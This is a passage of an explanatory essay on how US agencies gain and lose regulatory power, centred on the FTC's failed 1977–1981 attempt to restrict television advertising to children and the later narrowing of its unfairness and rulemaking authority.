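# Regulatory overreach, political backlash and the later oversight of technology

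## How agencies gain and lose power

In the United States, federal agencies write the detailed rules that govern car design, chemicals, advertising, workplace safety and telephone networks. Congress gives them their powers by statute and can narrow or withdraw them. Judges can also decide that an agency never had the power it used. Sometimes an agency loses power soon after trying something ambitious, and critics describe the sequence as overreach followed by backlash. The standard example is the Federal Trade Commission's attempt, in the late 1970s, to restrict television advertising to children. This history matters for artificial intelligence because any federal AI regulator would hold its powers on the same terms.

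### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress, not the Constitution, creates agencies, and an agency generally has only the authority that Congress delegates to it (Garvey and Stiff, 2023, *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*). In a 1986 case about the Federal Communications Commission, the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it.

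Congress can grant an agency narrow or very broad power. It may name the hazard and set a deadline, or it may tell the agency to regulate in the "public interest" and leave the rest to the agency's staff. The Supreme Court has accepted both kinds of grant, requiring only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. When Garvey and Stiff wrote, the Court had not struck down a statute for delegating too much since 1935. Congress delegates largely because agencies have technical expertise that legislators lack. Critics usually complain that the officials who write the rules answer less directly to voters than members of Congress do. A broad grant also leaves more room to argue about whether a given rule falls within it, and much of the dispute over overreach starts with that question.

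The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress founded in 1914 to police business conduct, has one of the broadest grants of power. Section 5 of its founding act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The ban on unfairness lets the Commission stop practices that harm consumers even when nobody deceives them, a power lawyers call its unfairness authority.

The Commission can enforce Section 5 against one company at a time. It issues a complaint, an administrative law judge hears the case, and the Commission can then order the company to stop. In general, the company faces a fine only if it later violates that order. The Commission can also issue binding rules for a whole industry, a procedure called rulemaking. Once a rule is in force, a company that knowingly breaks it is liable for penalties from the first violation. The FTC (2025) says it uses rulemaking to address common unfair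 or deceptive practices, where suing individual companies would not be enough.

Congress also decides who runs an agency and how secure their jobs are. Five commissioners lead the FTC, and for most of its history a president could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". That protection ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A president who dislikes such an agency's actions can now replace its members without waiting for Congress to change its powers.

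### How an agency makes a rule

Most agencies follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 when they make rules. Sometimes Congress orders a rule and sets a schedule. More often the agency surveys its field and picks its priorities, perhaps after an accident, a petition, a lawsuit or new data. It may publish an advance notice asking for ideas before it drafts anything. For most agencies, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews drafts of significant rules. It checks the estimate of costs and benefits and whether the rule fits the president's policies.

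The agency next publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must identify the law that authorises it. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, though the period for complicated rules can run to 180 days or more. The agency may not decide by counting the comments for and against, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) contrasts the process with a ballot initiative. The agency must base its decision on the record: the comments, scientific data, expert opinions and facts it gathered earlier. This is a sensible way to reach a reasoned decision, but an agency can follow every step correctly and still misjudge its political support, because no step measures it.

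After the comment period, the agency may drop, revise or finalize the proposal. A final rule includes a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the major criticisms. It normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days for major rules, and then binds people much as a statute does.

People harmed by the rule can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a court may throw out a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. An agency that loses because its reasoning was thin can in principle gather better evidence and issue the rule again, but one that loses because it lacked authority needs Congress to grant that authority first. Losses over authority have become more likely since 2024,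 when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

Since 1975, the FTC has had to follow a more demanding procedure when it writes rules against unfair or deceptive practices. This procedure, set out in Section 18 of the FTC Act, is often called Magnuson-Moss rulemaking after the sponsors of the 1975 law. Before it starts, the Commission must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It must define the banned practice "with specificity" and offer informal hearings at which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine witnesses. When another statute requires a particular rule, the Commission normally uses the ordinary, faster procedure.

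### Six ways to take power back

Congress and the courts can take power back from an agency in these ways:

- Congress passes a new statute that narrows or removes the power, which takes both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto.
- Congress adds an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids the agency to use its money for a stated purpose.
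- Congress cuts the agency's budget, so that the power survives with fewer people to use it.
- Congress cancels a single rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one.
- A court strikes down a rule because the agency skipped a required procedure or failed to support its conclusions with evidence.
- A court rules that the agency has no jurisdiction over the matter, sometimes because judges want clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political weight (the major questions doctrine).

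These tools differ in how hard they are to use and how long they last. Ordinary statutes are hard to pass, but Congress has to pass spending bills in some form every year, so members can use them to pass a clause that would fail by itself. A few members also control the key decisions, because congressional subcommittees set agency budgets and the rest of Congress usually adopts them without further review, according to the LSU Law Center's *Congressional Supervision*. A subcommittee can therefore cut funding for a programme it dislikes.

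Copeland (2008), in *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions*, sorted the riders in one year's spending law into four types. Some stopped an agency from finishing a particular proposed rule, some barred regulation in a whole area, some blocked enforcement of an existing rule, and some delayed a rule until the agency had met a condition. Riders have less effect on agencies that are funded by user fees or leave enforcement to the states. A rider generally lapses with the spending law that carries it, but Congress can renew it. In 1983 Congress barred the White House budget office from reviewing agricultural marketing orders, reportedly because farm interests were angry at how the office had handled them, and it was still renewing the ban every year when Copeland wrote 25 years later.

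The Congressional Review Act went almost unused for two decades. Between April 1996 and April 2008, agencies sent Congress nearly 48,000 final rules, and Congress cancelled only one, a workplace ergonomics rule, in March 2001. Cancellations were rare because a president will normally veto an attempt to cancel his own administration's rule, so the act works best just after the White House has changed hands. Congress then cancelled 16 rules in 2017 alone (Hart-Curran, 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*) and 22 in 2025, which brought the total to 42 (Ballotpedia, 2025). President Trump signed 38 of those cancellations. An agency that finishes an ambitious rule late in a president's term therefore runs a risk of cancellation that barely existed before 2017.

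Members of Congress also pressure agencies without changing any law. They hold hearings, question nominees and comment on proposed rules. Most of this has no legal force, but an agency that depends on those members for its funding has reason to listen.

### Overreach and backlash

Overreach is a regulatory move that critics judge to exceed an agency's legal power or its public support. These are separate complaints, since a lawful rule can be unpopular and a popular one can exceed the agency's legal power. The label reflects one side's view, and whether a given move overreached is often in dispute. Heather, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a paper in which two former antitrust officials accuse the FTC of "a troubling history of rulemaking overreach". Supporters of those rules could describe the same events as industry punishing an agency for doing its job.

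Backlash is a reaction by Congress, the courts, industry or the public that reverses a regulatory move or cuts the agency's powers. In everyday speech the word usually means a conservative reaction to progressive change. Mansbridge and Shames (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, wanted a politically neutral definition and proposed limiting the term to acts of coercive power, which excludes persuasion. A neutral definition is sensible, but excluding persuasion works less well for the study of regulators, because an agency loses its power just the same when an honest argument changes legislators' minds. Including persuasion does mean that some fairly ordinary lawmaking counts as backlash.

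Consumers, as well as businesses, have produced backlash against regulation. In *When Consumers Oppose Consumer Protection*, Vogel (1990) studied four successful grass-roots campaigns against federal health and safety rules. Drivers objected to a 1974 requirement that new cars have an engine interlock tied to the seat belts. A second campaign opposed a 1967 rule that withheld highway money from states without motorcycle helmet laws, and a third opposed the Food and Drug Administration's ban on the sweetener saccharin, which Congress overturned in 1977. In the fourth, which began to succeed in 1987, gay activists pressed the same agency to approve AIDS drugs faster.

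Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke backlash by imposing losses, by overreaching or by upsetting arrangements that people value. An industry that stands to lose money from a rule has a motive to fight it whether or not the rule goes too far. So a backlash against a rule is weak evidence that the rule overreached.

### Three tests for every case

News of an agency's defeat often concerns a single rule, and the statute behind it is unchanged. The text of statutes and riders and the holdings of courts show whether the law itself changed. When an agency loses in court over evidence, the loss counts as a change in the law only if the judges also set a standard that later rules must meet.

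It is harder to establish that a defeat made an agency stop using a power it still had, because agencies go quiet for other reasons too. An agency may have new leaders who want fewer rules, too few staff, or no current problem that calls for a rule. It may also be holding back on purpose. *The Administrative State's Passive Virtues* (Jacobs, 2014) compares agencies with courts that use technical grounds to avoid ruling on difficult cases, and finds this kind of strategic restraint at agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Such restraint may be good judgement. The most convincing evidence that a defeat caused the silence would be officials saying so, or a sharp drop in activity that a change of leadership cannot explain. At the FTC, it will be harder to separate the effects of a defeat from those of new leadership now that presidents can replace commissioners at will.

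How long a backlash constrains an agency depends on the form it takes. A rider has a formal expiry date. A new statute or a cancellation under the Congressional Review Act stands until Congress acts again. An agency's reluctance has no formal end, so deciding when it ended takes judgement. The best marker is usually the agency's next attempt at something comparable.

The cases differ in how the agency lost its power, or kept it. The children's advertising proceeding comes first because Congress responded with a new statute and pressure on the Commission's funding, and because its effects extend to privacy, data security and AI. Angry drivers, more than industry, moved Congress to act against the seat-belt interlock. A court threw out the federal asbestos ban in 1991 because it found the agency's evidence inadequate. The Food and Drug Administration was found to lack jurisdiction over tobacco,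 then gained it by statute in 2009. Congress cancelled the ergonomics rule and a broadband privacy rule individually. Children's television, children's online privacy and the Do Not Call registry, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, are included for comparison because Congress backed the regulators. The last case, AI regulation since 2023, is still unfolding.

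## The attempt to restrict television advertising to children, 1977 to 1981

Michael Pertschuk, President Carter's choice, became chairman of the FTC in the spring of 1977. He had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commission, and consumer groups regarded him as an ally. Congress had confirmed and expanded the Commission's rulemaking power two years earlier, and the agency was using it heavily. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, count more than two dozen industry-wide rules that it proposed between 1971 and 1980, on subjects from hearing aids to funerals. Most of these proceedings began before Pertschuk arrived, but the plan to restrict television advertising to children began under him, and he became its public face.

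### The petitions and the proposal

In 1977 groups of parents, teachers, paediatricians and dentists petitioned the Commission to act. The petitioners included Action for Children's Television, a parents' organisation, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which campaigns on nutrition. The head of the Food and Drug Administration wrote that December to support restrictions on advertising sugared food to children.

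Tracy Westen, then the Commission's deputy director for consumer protection, ran the proceeding. Westen (2006) later described, in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, what his staff knew when they started. Children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, some 7,000 of them for sugared products. Psychologists reported that children of three, four or five often thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. The average child had fourteen decayed teeth by age eighteen.

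The staff set out its case in a 346-page report in early 1978, and the Commission opened the proceeding that April. It asked for comments on three main remedies:

- a ban on all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something
- a ban on advertising the most heavily sugared products, the ones that cause tooth decay, to older children of roughly eight to eleven
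- a requirement that companies advertising other sugared products, such as soft drinks, to older children pay for health messages, either inside the advertisement or as separate commercials.

The staff also floated smaller ideas, such as limiting the number of commercials in children's programmes or stopping programme hosts from selling products, but it did not publish the text of a rule. Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor who thought the whole proceeding badly run, counted three possible actions and four milder alternatives in the staff's report, and called the result complex and confusing in *The Wages of Zealotry* (1980). The vagueness also hurt the proposal politically, I would guess more than is usually recognised, because a cereal company reading the notice could not know which version it would face and had good reason to fight the harshest.

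### The legal theory

The staff had to show that the commercials were unfair or deceptive. It relied on older cases in which the Commission had held that a seller can deceive by leaving out an important fact, and it did not claim that the commercials made false statements. In some of those cases the Commission had stopped companies from dressing actors in white coats and stethoscopes, because viewers would assume that doctors recommended the product. The staff reasoned that a four-year-old who does not know that a commercial is a sales pitch is missing the most important fact about it. By that reasoning, every commercial deceives that child, even if its claims are accurate.

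For older children, who understand what a commercial is for, the staff turned to the Commission's unfairness authority. The staff argued that a ten-year-old cannot weigh the pleasure of a sweet today against dental damage years later, so advertising that exploits this weakness is unfair. In *The "kid vid" crusade*, Mnookin and Foote (1980) objected that the Commission had relied mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, rather than on deception, which had well-established limits.

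Westen and Pertschuk considered the proposal traditional because the law already let minors cancel contracts and set minimum ages for work and marriage. Critics replied that the advertisements were truthful and that parents did the buying. Gellhorn argued that Congress had never meant the Commission's powers to reach so far into family life. Westen answered that companies would hardly spend $15 billion a year (the figure he gave in 2005) advertising to children if only the parents' opinion mattered. This is a good reply to the claim that the advertising was harmless, but it leaves open whether a federal agency or parents should deal with the harm.

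### Captain Kangaroo, *I Love Lucy* and potato chips

The staff never managed to turn the theory into a rule. Young children mostly watched television alongside older people. Westen's team considered banning advertisements in any programme where young children made up a set share of the audience. At 50 percent, the rule would have covered only one programme, "Captain Kangaroo", a morning show for small children. To reach the Saturday morning cartoons, the staff would have had to lower the threshold to about 19 percent. The rule would then have banned commercials in programmes where more than 80 percent of viewers were older children and adults.

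They tried other wordings. A ban on commercials "aimed at" young children raised the question of whether to judge aim by the advertiser's intent or by the effect on the audience. A ban tied to the programmes young children liked most would have removed advertisements from their favourite, the adult comedy "I Love Lucy", and left them in the cartoons.

Constitutional limits on the regulation of advertising were also tightening. In 1976 the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment's protection of free speech to ordinary commercial advertising. The following year a federal appeals court narrowed one of the Commission's orders against an egg producers' association, holding that a remedy may go no further than necessary to prevent deception. A commercial that misleads a four-year-old may inform an adult watching with the child, and a ban set at 19 percent would have kept it from both. MacLeod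 and colleagues think the staff's eventual admission that it could not design an effective ban would have been enough for a court to strike one down.

The staff struggled to define which sugared products the advertising ban would cover, because they had to support any definition with evidence in the record. They tried defining candy by its chocolate content, but then found a Swedish study that seemed to link eating more chocolate with less tooth decay. Dried fruit turned out to be worse for teeth than many sweets because it sticks to them, and potato chips were among the worst foods because they stick and then quickly turn to acid. The paid health messages failed because the staff could not show that soft drink commercials shaped children's long-term attitudes to nutrition.

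It was also unclear who would pay for children's television if the commercials were banned. Gellhorn put the advertising revenue from children's programmes at more than $600 million a year. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had already declined to ban the commercials, and the FTC had no power to make stations carry programmes without them.

I think the Commission could have known much of this in 1978. The problem of mixed audiences follows from ordinary viewing figures, and Gellhorn described it in print more than a year before the staff conceded it. The 1978 report mentioned the difficulty of drawing lines, but the staff expected the Commission to settle it by using its discretion. Agencies hold hearings partly to discover what will work, but the Commission had opened its most provocative proceeding without one workable draft.

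### The "national nanny" and the industry fund

The Washington Post attacked the plan in an editorial on 1 March 1978, weeks before the formal notice. It accepted that few parents would object to children eating less sugar, but called the proposal "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny".

In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on the episode, Pertschuk (1981) explains why the *Washington Post* editorial did so much damage. The *Post* usually sided with regulators, so members of Congress could now attack the proceeding at little political risk. The editorial also took away his best argument. He had presented the rule as a defence of the family against advertisers, but opponents could now describe it as the government pushing parents aside.

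The opposing industries raised an unprecedented amount of money for a fight over an agency rule. Pertschuk, citing the Washington Star, puts the fund at $16 million. Westen gives the same figure and says it equalled a quarter of the Commission's budget. Other accounts give $30 million. Cereal, sugar, candy and toy companies joined the broadcasters, along with farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette companies also joined because they expected to be the next target, although they did not advertise to children. Thomas Boggs, the lawyer who coordinated the lobbying, once told Pertschuk he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. Pertschuk had only his general counsel and a handful of staff, and a criminal statute barred them from spending public money on lobbying Congress directly.

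### The suit to disqualify Pertschuk

Trade associations also went to court to remove the chairman, Pertschuk, from the case. He had said in speeches that advertisers "seize on the child's trust and exploit it", and that children's advertising was "inherently unfair", though the Commission had yet to decide whether it was. In 1978 a federal trial judge ruled that he had prejudged the facts and barred him from taking part.

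The appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in December 1979, in *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC*. It held, by a split vote, that a court may disqualify an official from a rulemaking only on clear and convincing proof of "an unalterably closed mind" on critical matters. The test is demanding and sensible, because officials who write rules are closer to legislators than to judges and are usually appointed because they already have views.

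Although the industry had lost the case on the law, Pertschuk withdrew to make sure that the proceeding looked fair. Robert Pitofsky, whom Gellhorn considered the most knowledgeable commissioner, had also stayed out, because he had once been active in an organisation that was sponsoring the rule. Another panel of the same court declined to rule yet on the Commission's special procedures, but said that they raised "serious doubts" about the proceeding's validity.

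### Congress closes in

Members of Congress first targeted the Commission's funding. In 1978 the Commission took what Pertschuk calls a bruising from its House appropriations subcommittee, which lobbyists were asking to deny funds for the children's inquiry, and then from the full House. By late 1979 the appropriations committees had threatened to withhold all of the Commission's funding until Congress passed a new law governing it.

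Complaints about the FTC extended beyond children's television. Funeral directors, used car dealers, insurers, doctors and an encyclopaedia publisher also wanted relief, and business lobbyists described their coalition as the "victims of the FTC". In the autumn of 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee heard seven days of testimony, nearly all of it from companies and trade associations. The House voted by about two to one to kill the rule on funeral prices.

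The Senate committee's bill went well beyond the dispute over children's advertising. It would have stopped the Commission from using unfairness as a ground for acting against any advertising. According to the *Congressional Record* (1980), Senator Edmund Muskie said on 7 February that he was "not at all persuaded" that children's advertising should be banned, but he still called it "overkill" to weaken the Commission's authority over all advertising in order to stop one inquiry.

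By then labour unions, consumer groups and organisations of the elderly had formed a coalition to defend the Commission. Nearly a hundred newspapers had run editorials criticising Congress, and the television programme "60 Minutes" had broadcast a report on the lobbying. Carter promised to veto any bill that would cripple the agency. On 24 April 1980 he met the House and Senate negotiators at the White House and told them which provisions he would not accept, and the senators gave way.

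The deal came too late to keep the agency open. The Attorney General had just advised that an agency without an appropriation must stop work, and the Commission's temporary funding ran out at the end of April. It closed for a day on 1 May 1980, until Congress voted it more money. The committees had shown that they could carry out their threat.

### What the 1980 Act did

Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. The act barred the Commission, with no end date, from issuing a rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or any "substantially similar" one, on the ground that the advertising was unfair. It also froze the proceeding until the Commission published the text of a proposed rule, and it forbade the Commission to spend money through fiscal year 1982 on starting any new unfairness rulemaking against commercial advertising. The Commission could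 still legally issue a children's rule based on deception. Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) point out in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that it could also still bring unfairness cases against individual advertisers.

A second proceeding concerned the private bodies that set and certify quality standards for some 20,000 products. The Commission had suggested that these bodies make their procedures more open and let affected firms and consumers appeal. Congress took away the Commission's power to write such a rule under Section 18. Kintner and colleagues saw one possible alternative, the Commission's separate authority over unfair methods of competition, but doubted that every court would accept it. The Commission abandoned the idea in 1985.

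The funeral rule fared best. Congress forbade the Commission to spend money on issuing it unless the rule was limited to price disclosure and bans on misrepresentation, boycotts, forced package sales and charges that the customer had not approved. The Commission had already cut its draft substantially in 1979. In July 1982 it approved a final rule that included the itemised price lists the industry most disliked. Pertschuk credits the rule's survival to its simplicity, to support from the elderly and to the rest of business having little interest in defending the small firms that opposed it. Lobbyists against the children's rule had worked to defeat the House amendment protecting funeral directors because they feared it would discredit the whole bill.

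The spending limits worked like appropriations riders, although Congress put them in the statute that authorised the Commission's budget. Most of them expired on 30 September 1982. In April 1980, before the statute became law, the Commission withdrew its request that the trademark office cancel the "Formica" trademark, because it expected Congress to forbid such cases. The Commission had argued that the word had become a generic term.

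### The two-house veto and how it ended

Congress also gave itself a veto over every new FTC rule. The Commission had to send each final rule to both houses and wait 90 days of continuous session. If both passed a resolution of disapproval in that time, the rule did not take effect. The president had no part in the process, unlike under the later Congressional Review Act.

Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to report on the results, which they did in *Impact of Congressional Review on Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking and Rulemaking Processes* (1982). The Commission had submitted only two rules. One loosened restrictions on promotional games in shops and petrol stations, and the waiting period delayed it by about nine months although nobody opposed it. The other required used car dealers to put a sticker on each car stating the warranty terms and any known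 major defects. Congress vetoed it on 26 May 1982.

The GAO found little sign that the veto had changed the Commission's other decisions, and the commissioners who had voted to end the children's proceeding said it had played no part in that decision. One commissioner, however, said he had declined to support a new rulemaking because of the "threat of congressional retribution in some form". This is rare direct testimony that political pressure kept an agency from using a power it still had, but it comes from one commissioner and concerns one decision. Two others told the GAO that they could not separate the veto's effect from that of other pressures against new rules.

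In 1982 the appeals court in Washington struck down Congress's veto over FTC rules, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1983, after the provision had expired. Under the Constitution, a measure that changes people's legal rights must pass both houses and go to the president. The veto required a vote of both houses but bypassed the president.

### Why the proceeding closed

After the Act, the Commission told its staff to review the record to see whether deception alone could support a rule. Westen describes 60,000 pages of expert material and 6,000 pages of oral testimony. In their report of 31 March 1981, the staff found that children of six and under trust television advertising indiscriminately and do not understand that it is trying to persuade them. They also found that only a ban would help, and that any ban would cover too many viewers in some programmes and miss too many children in others.

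In 1978 the staff held that advertising for sugary foods shaped children's attitudes to food and harmed their teeth. In 1981 it said that the evidence did not establish either point. MacLeod and colleagues, who compare the two reports, note that the staff also dropped other claims, such as that advertising to children was "unconscionable" and that it stirred up conflict between children and parents.

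The Commission closed the proceeding on 30 September 1981. According to the GAO, the Commission thought the factual questions were unlikely to be settled, did not want to spend more on them, and doubted it could find a remedy justifiable in law or policy.

People who were close to these events disagree about whether those were the real reasons. Pertschuk was not surprised by the outcome, because he thought an agency reflects what Congress wants whether or not Congress writes it down. Westen says that politics was the main cause. Reagan had won the 1980 election, the incoming chairman opposed the rule, and by March 1981 the rule no longer had the votes. MacLeod, a former director of an FTC bureau, accepts that political pressure made the staff more careful but argues that their analysis was sound. I think the two explanations are compatible. The Act had removed the legal basis for the sugar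 ban, which depended mostly on unfairness, but it had not affected the deception argument for protecting the youngest children. The staff accepted the factual core of that argument but gave up on the remedy, for reasons that Westen, who still believes in the cause, describes as real.

### What Westen and Pertschuk concluded

Westen's main regret is that the staff put every remedy into one proceeding. This "flushed out and organized every potential opponent", he says, and those opponents then pooled their money. He would now pursue the remedies one at a time. The funeral rule offers some support for this approach, since it threatened one weak industry and survived. But the Commission already had around twenty other rulemakings under way or just finished, and their targets had joined forces too. Splitting the children's proposal would have left that alliance in place, though it might have kept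 out the toy makers and the soft drink companies, and perhaps given the staff time to discover the audience problem on a smaller scale.

Pertschuk's regrets are about his political judgment, which he criticizes harshly. Before starting the proceeding, he made what he calls a rough political calculation that the broadcasters were powerful but few senators would want to side with "junk food" advertisers against children's health. He had worked for a committee with a liberal majority and had not realized that deaths, retirements and elections had changed it. He had also told people that Congress would have to "break my arm" before he gave up the proceeding.

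Pertschuk had also neglected the people who controlled his budget. He first visited Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House appropriations subcommittee, a few days before a hearing in March 1979. Boggs had already visited Early. At the hearing, Early asked what the Commission had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, his home city, and walked out. Pertschuk's staff then searched the Worcester newspaper for advertisements showing discounts that Commission cases had made possible, and Pertschuk sent Early a long letter about them. A year later, Early praised the agency's work.

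The episode seems to show that an agency should build support among its overseers early. Pertschuk recommends something similar but doubts that it would have been enough. He estimates that by late 1979 almost anything labelled regulatory reform would have passed the House by two to one and the Senate by three to two.

### A zealous agency or an organised backlash?

In the standard account, the Commission caused its own troubles. Gellhorn gives the most careful version. He concedes that all but three of the rulemakings began before Pertschuk became chairman, and that several rested on solid evidence of abuse. But he points out that the agencies responsible for workplace and product safety faced the same turn in opinion against regulation and survived more or less intact. He concludes that the children's proceeding made the difference, because it exemplified every complaint about the Commission.

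Legal scholar Luke Herrine argues in *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021) that this account gets both the law and the history wrong. He says the initiatives of the 1970s were popular, and the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash. He develops the argument in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine* (2022). Congress and the consumer movement had been pressing the Commission to do more, and research on children's diets had been building up for years. Newly organised business lobbies defeated a proposed consumer protection agency in 1978 and then targeted the FTC. Officials sympathetic to those lobbies took over the Commission under Reagan, and their version of events became the accepted one.

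The claim about Congress is well supported. Gellhorn, who takes the opposing view, agrees that as late as 1977 members were complaining that the Commission moved too slowly. Herrine's evidence for popularity is weaker. He mentions polls, which he doesn't name in the call, and press reports of shelves full of supportive comments, but people who write to an agency are not a representative sample of the public. Popularity would also have mattered less than it sounds. The public liked the funeral rule, yet Pertschuk recalls that a congressman could say before the House vote that no constituent had written to support the Commission.

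Herrine also suggests that the Post turned on the proposal partly because its publisher thought the paper had become too hostile to business and partly because it depended on advertising. These motives may have played a part, but the Post was also among the first papers to attack Congress in late 1979 for trying to cripple the Commission, which fits poorly with the theory that its owners wanted the agency tamed. Pertschuk, who had strong reason to dismiss the "nanny" charge, called it "at least, arguable", though he considered the other charges against the Commission almost wholly spurious.

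Herrine seems right to me about why Congress attacked so much of the agency's work at once. Dislike of one proposal about cereal commercials does not explain bills to protect funeral directors, insurers and the owner of a countertop trademark. The standard account better explains why this proposal was so easy to attack and, in the end, impossible to finish. No court ever ruled that the Commission lacked the power to restrict advertising to children, so if the proceeding was overreach, it was because the Commission misjudged its political support and its ability to write a workable rule.

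## How the Commission's unfairness and rulemaking powers narrowed after 1980

The children's advertising proceeding closed in 1981, but it left the Commission less able to act on other subjects too. By then the Commission had adopted a stricter definition of an unfair practice, which Congress later made law. The Commission also proposed almost no new consumer protection rules for about forty years. Lawyers still disagree about whether the statute or the agency's leaders caused this.

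### Two definitions of unfairness

Section 5 banned unfair practices for decades without defining them. The Commission supplied a definition in 1964, when it justified a rule requiring health warnings on cigarettes. It would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses. The Supreme Court accepted these criteria in 1972 in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, a competition case against a trading-stamp company. The Court wrote that the Commission, "like a court of equity", could consider public values beyond the existing law. A court of equity decides by fairness where strict rules don't provide an answer.

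These criteria could cover a wide range of conduct. MacLeod and colleagues recall that Pertschuk suggested rules, on public policy grounds, to stop businesses from hiring illegal immigrants or cheating on their taxes. He also suggested requiring companies with repeated environmental violations to put an environmentalist on their boards. These ideas had little to do with how a company treated its customers.

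On 17 December 1980 the Commission narrowed its definition of unfairness in a policy statement, which it sent to two senators. It dropped the morality criterion and said it would call a practice unfair only if it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. MacLeod and colleagues describe the statement as an attempt to head off Congress's limits on the unfairness power. But Carter had signed those limits into law more than six months earlier, so the Commission was more likely trying to save what remained of the power.

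Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. A later Commission could have withdrawn its policy statement, but only Congress can change the statute. The 1994 law also set how much weight the Commission could give public policy when deciding whether a practice was unfair.

| | 1964 criteria, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1972 | 1980 test, statute since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | One criterion of three; covers consumers, competitors and other businesses | Always required; must be substantial, actual or likely, and fall on consumers |
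| Avoidability | Not mentioned | Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury |
| Benefits | Not mentioned | Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury |
| Public policy | A criterion in its own right | May serve as evidence, but not as a primary basis |
| Morality | A criterion in its own right | Dropped |

### A cereal commercial under both definitions

Suppose a company runs a commercial where a cartoon tiger urges five-year-olds to ask for a heavily sugared cereal. Under the 1964 criteria, the Commission could fairly easily make a case against it. It could say that a sales pitch to a five-year-old offends public policy, because the law already protects minors from bad bargains, for instance by letting them cancel contracts. It could call the commercial unscrupulous because the child takes the tiger for a friend and doesn't know that it is selling something.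 The injury would be tooth decay. The Commission would not have to consider what the child's parents could have done, or what viewers would lose if the commercial disappeared.

Under the 1980 test, the Commission must prove the injury by showing that the commercial leads children to eat more of the cereal and that the cereal harms their teeth. In 1981, after three years of work, the staff could not establish either link.

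The Commission must then show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. For cereal commercials aimed at young children, that depends on whether the consumer is the parent or the child. A parent can refuse to buy the cereal. The Commission has a much better argument if the consumer is the child, because a five-year-old cannot see through the commercial. The statute refers to "consumers themselves", which leaves room for both readings.

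Finally, the Commission must weigh the benefits of the advertising, which informs adult viewers about the product and pays for the programme. The case would probably fail at the first step, before the Commission had to decide about the parents. The Commission never applied the new test to its 1978 proposal, because the 1980 Act had already barred it from using unfairness there.

A different commercial could still fail the newer test if the tiger showed children how to climb onto a hot stove to reach the cereal. A child could be burned before a parent could step in, and the company would not need that scene to sell cereal.

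### The defence of the narrower test

Beales and Muris (2015), in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, defend the Commission's more limited role after 1981. Both have an interest in the question, since they held senior posts there in the 1980s and again in the early 2000s, when Muris was chairman. They argue that competition punishes most sellers who disappoint their customers, that contract and property law deals with much of the rest, and that an agency is useful where neither works well. For example, a shopper can tell whether a food tastes good but not whether it lowers the risk of cancer, and a driver may never learn that a repair was unnecessary. They conclude that the Commission should act as a referee in the economy, "not the star player", and consider it inappropriate for unelected officials to reshape whole industries by rule.

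The 1980 test fits this view closely. If consumers could easily have avoided a harm, competition can usually deal with it, and if a practice does more good than harm, a ban makes consumers worse off.

Muris also wanted to tighten the law on deception. In a 1982 memo to the commissioners, he listed cases and proposals that he thought discredited the agency. One official had suggested challenging a commercial that showed a happily married couple, because the advertiser could not prove that its product made marriages happy. The Commission had also sued over the claim that a hair dye was permanent, because the dye did not colour hair that had not yet grown. The Commission adopted a policy statement on deception in 1983, over Pertschuk's dissent.

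The defence is persuasive on the main point, because an agency that can ban a practice across the economy ought to show that the practice hurts people, and the 1964 criteria did not require that. The new test still allowed strong rules. In 1984, under a chairman hostile to regulation, the Commission banned several harsh terms in consumer loan contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year.

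The requirement to weigh benefits is easier to criticise. Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*, argues that cost-benefit analysis in general favours business because a company can calculate what a rule will cost it more easily than anyone can put a value on, say, better health in children. The problem is real, but it is more a reason to estimate benefits carefully than to return to judging whether conduct is immoral.

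### The steps of a Section 18 rulemaking

The definition of unfairness limits what the Commission can ban. Section 18 controls how it can ban a practice for a whole industry. Congress created the procedure in 1975 and added several requirements in the 1980 Act, which the list marks with the year. The Commission must:

1. publish an advance notice describing the problem, its aims and possible alternatives, invite comments, and send the notice to its two oversight committees in Congress (1980)
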